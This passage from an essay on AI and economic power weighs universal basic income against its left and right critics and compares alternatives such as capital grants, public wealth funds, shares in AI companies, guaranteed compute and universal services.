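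If payments win votes, they could protect recipients or help a bad government stay in office. Van Parijs and Vanderborght expect a universal payment to leave less room for political favours, because officials can't choose who gets it. Politicians can still choose how much to pay and when. Alaska paid its largest dividend, $3,284, in autumn 2022, shortly before voters re-elected Governor Dunleavy, though high oil prices had also made the payment affordable.

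Uruguay's voters could compare a government that paid them with one that had not. Once every party supported a basic income, voters could reward a party only for promising to increase it, though they could still punish one that cut it if elections remained fair.

### Critics on the left and right

Acemoglu and Johnson firmly reject basic income. In passages that the economist Michael Roberts quotes in a review, they object that it wastes money on people who don't need it and that most people want to contribute something. Worse, in their view, adopting it means accepting the technology elite's picture of itself as a talented few who support everybody else. They say it "pacifies the rest of the population and amplifies the status differences".

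Their complaint about waste is the easiest to answer. Well-off people would pay the money back in tax, and means-tested aid misses many of the people it is meant for. Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite a French government report that found only about half the people entitled to France's minimum income claimed it. They also argue that a basic income would help people contribute, because someone could take a low-paid or uncertain job without losing the payment.

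The complaint about status is harder to dismiss, because a few owners who paid for everyone else might well feel entitled to decide how everyone else lived. Acemoglu and Johnson would rather create new tasks for workers. That is better if it can be done, but it would not help people if AI could do any task more cheaply than they could. Roberts criticises them from the left for stopping at taxes, regulation and unions when their own argument seems to point towards common ownership of the technology.

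Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, objects that a basic income leaves the same people in charge of technology. Supermarkets installed self-checkouts because executives wanted to save on wages, and customers now do some of the cashiers' work. Talk of compensation can make such decisions look inevitable. Companies may also automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the people they replace. Liu wants stronger unions, employee ownership and new rules on data, so that workers have a say before companies bring in new machines.

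A supporter of basic income could agree with nearly all of this. Liu accepts that the payment would help displaced workers. People with a secure income also have more time to organise, and taxing the companies that automate would make them pay for some of the harm. Unions and workplace votes give power to people who have jobs, so they would be weakest when many people had lost their jobs and most needed a basic income.

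Technology leaders' enthusiasm for a basic income has made other critics suspicious. In *AI, universal basic income, and power*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues that promoting it helps these leaders win public acceptance for AI and present themselves as benefactors. He borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic violence" for domination that works because people come to see it as natural. He also notes that these leaders offer people money without promising free access to AI itself.

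This may be right about some of their motives, but a payment's effect on power depends on its terms, whoever proposes it. Thomas Paine argued for universal payments more than two centuries before AI companies existed. Sam Altman has also grown less keen on basic income and now talks about shared ownership, so the same suspicion would apply to that.

MacIntyre's conservative case is about character as well as politics. He thinks work gives most people discipline and a recognised place in the world, and that without it they would drift into idleness. But people could keep working while receiving a basic income, and the American trial provides little evidence that they would become idle, since recipients cut their work by only an hour or two a week.

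He is more persuasive about dependence on the state. Defenders of a basic income can reply that people already depend on employers and benefit officers, who have more discretion over individuals than a universal scheme would allow. That reply is strong while people have several sources of income, but weak if the government is the only source left. Owning assets would then protect people better than receiving a payment.

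### What people could own instead

Trammell and Ho rank the alternatives by how much control they give citizens over capital. Voluntary giving by the rich gives citizens none. Under a basic income, citizens' only control comes from voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder, and the fund keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. If citizens own shares themselves, they can receive dividends and vote as shareholders without going through the state.

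| | Who owns the asset | Who can stop the benefit | Can people sell it? | Does it carry a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The legislature | No | No |
| Individual capital grant | Each person | Nobody, short of confiscation | Usually, after a waiting period | Only if people hold voting shares directly |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The legislature, by spending the income on something else | No | Yes, but the fund's managers cast it |
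| Shares in AI companies | Each person | The company's board, by withholding dividends | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Depends on the class of share |
| Guaranteed compute | Usually the company that runs the data centre | Whoever runs the data centre | Depends on the rules | No |
| Universal services | The state or its contractors | The legislature | No | No |

People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might still do it for them: many people would save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership protects even those who don't own much. They compare this last benefit to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect owners' neighbours from oppression too.

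A **capital grant** is harder to take back than a monthly payment. Britain put at least £250 into an account for nearly every child born between September 2002 and the start of 2011. A new government then stopped the scheme, but children who already had accounts kept them. Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury similarly puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028.

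At a 7% return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, which is useful but far too little to live on. A person would need $300,000 to draw $12,000 a year at 4%. Giving that much to every American adult would cost $81 trillion, more than two and a half times the country's GDP.

People who own shares can sell them. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often because they needed the money, and managers and investors ended up owning much of the property.

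Alaska has a better model. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave eligible people shares in new regional and village corporations that received land and money. The shares carry votes and can pay dividends. Congress originally banned selling them only until 1991, but before then it changed the law so that the ban continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban keeps ownership widespread, but it also prevents shareholders who urgently need cash from selling.

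Shares give people power only if they carry enough votes to affect decisions. Even if every American owned ordinary shares in Anthropic, they could not outvote its founders. The accounts for American children have a similar limitation, because they hold funds whose managers vote the shares.

In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The fund might invest in AI companies and pay its returns directly to citizens. It could be powerful if it voted its shares, but its managers would hold that power. Alaska's governor, for example, appoints every member of the board that runs the state's Permanent Fund. A president who controlled a national fund might use it to influence AI companies as well as to pay citizens.

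In 2024 Altman suggested **guaranteed compute**, which would give each person a share of a powerful model's computing time to use, sell or give away. This would answer Bélisle-Pipon's complaint about access, and people could use their share to start a business. But whoever runs the data centre could cut people off or give them a worse model. People would be safer running open-weight models on hardware they owned, although those models are less capable than the best ones.

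**Universal services** would provide necessities such as housing and food directly. A government could still punish opponents by evicting a tenant, or by closing a food programme as local leaders in Greenwood, Mississippi, did in the 1960s. Services that everybody shares, such as street lighting, are safer from political punishment than those that officials allocate person by person, because it is hard to cut off a shared service for one dissident.

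Trammell and Ho's most extreme option would give each citizen some of the machinery and a switch to turn it off. This would restore something like the power to strike. If 100 million people controlled equal shares of a country's machines and a tenth of them objected to a new law, they could stop a tenth of production. But criminals could steal the switches, foreign governments could hack them, and police who could arrest the owners could probably make them hand over control. Trammell and Ho accept that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely risky.

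All of these schemes would be easier to win while most people's work was still needed. They would also take time to build. If a government put 1% of GDP into a fund every year, and the fund's returns exceeded economic growth by three percentage points, the fund would be worth about 27% of GDP after 20 years. Paying out 4% of that each year would give every American adult only about a tenth of a $12,000 basic income. If AI took most jobs within those 20 years, people would have to rely on tax-funded payments long before the fund could support them.
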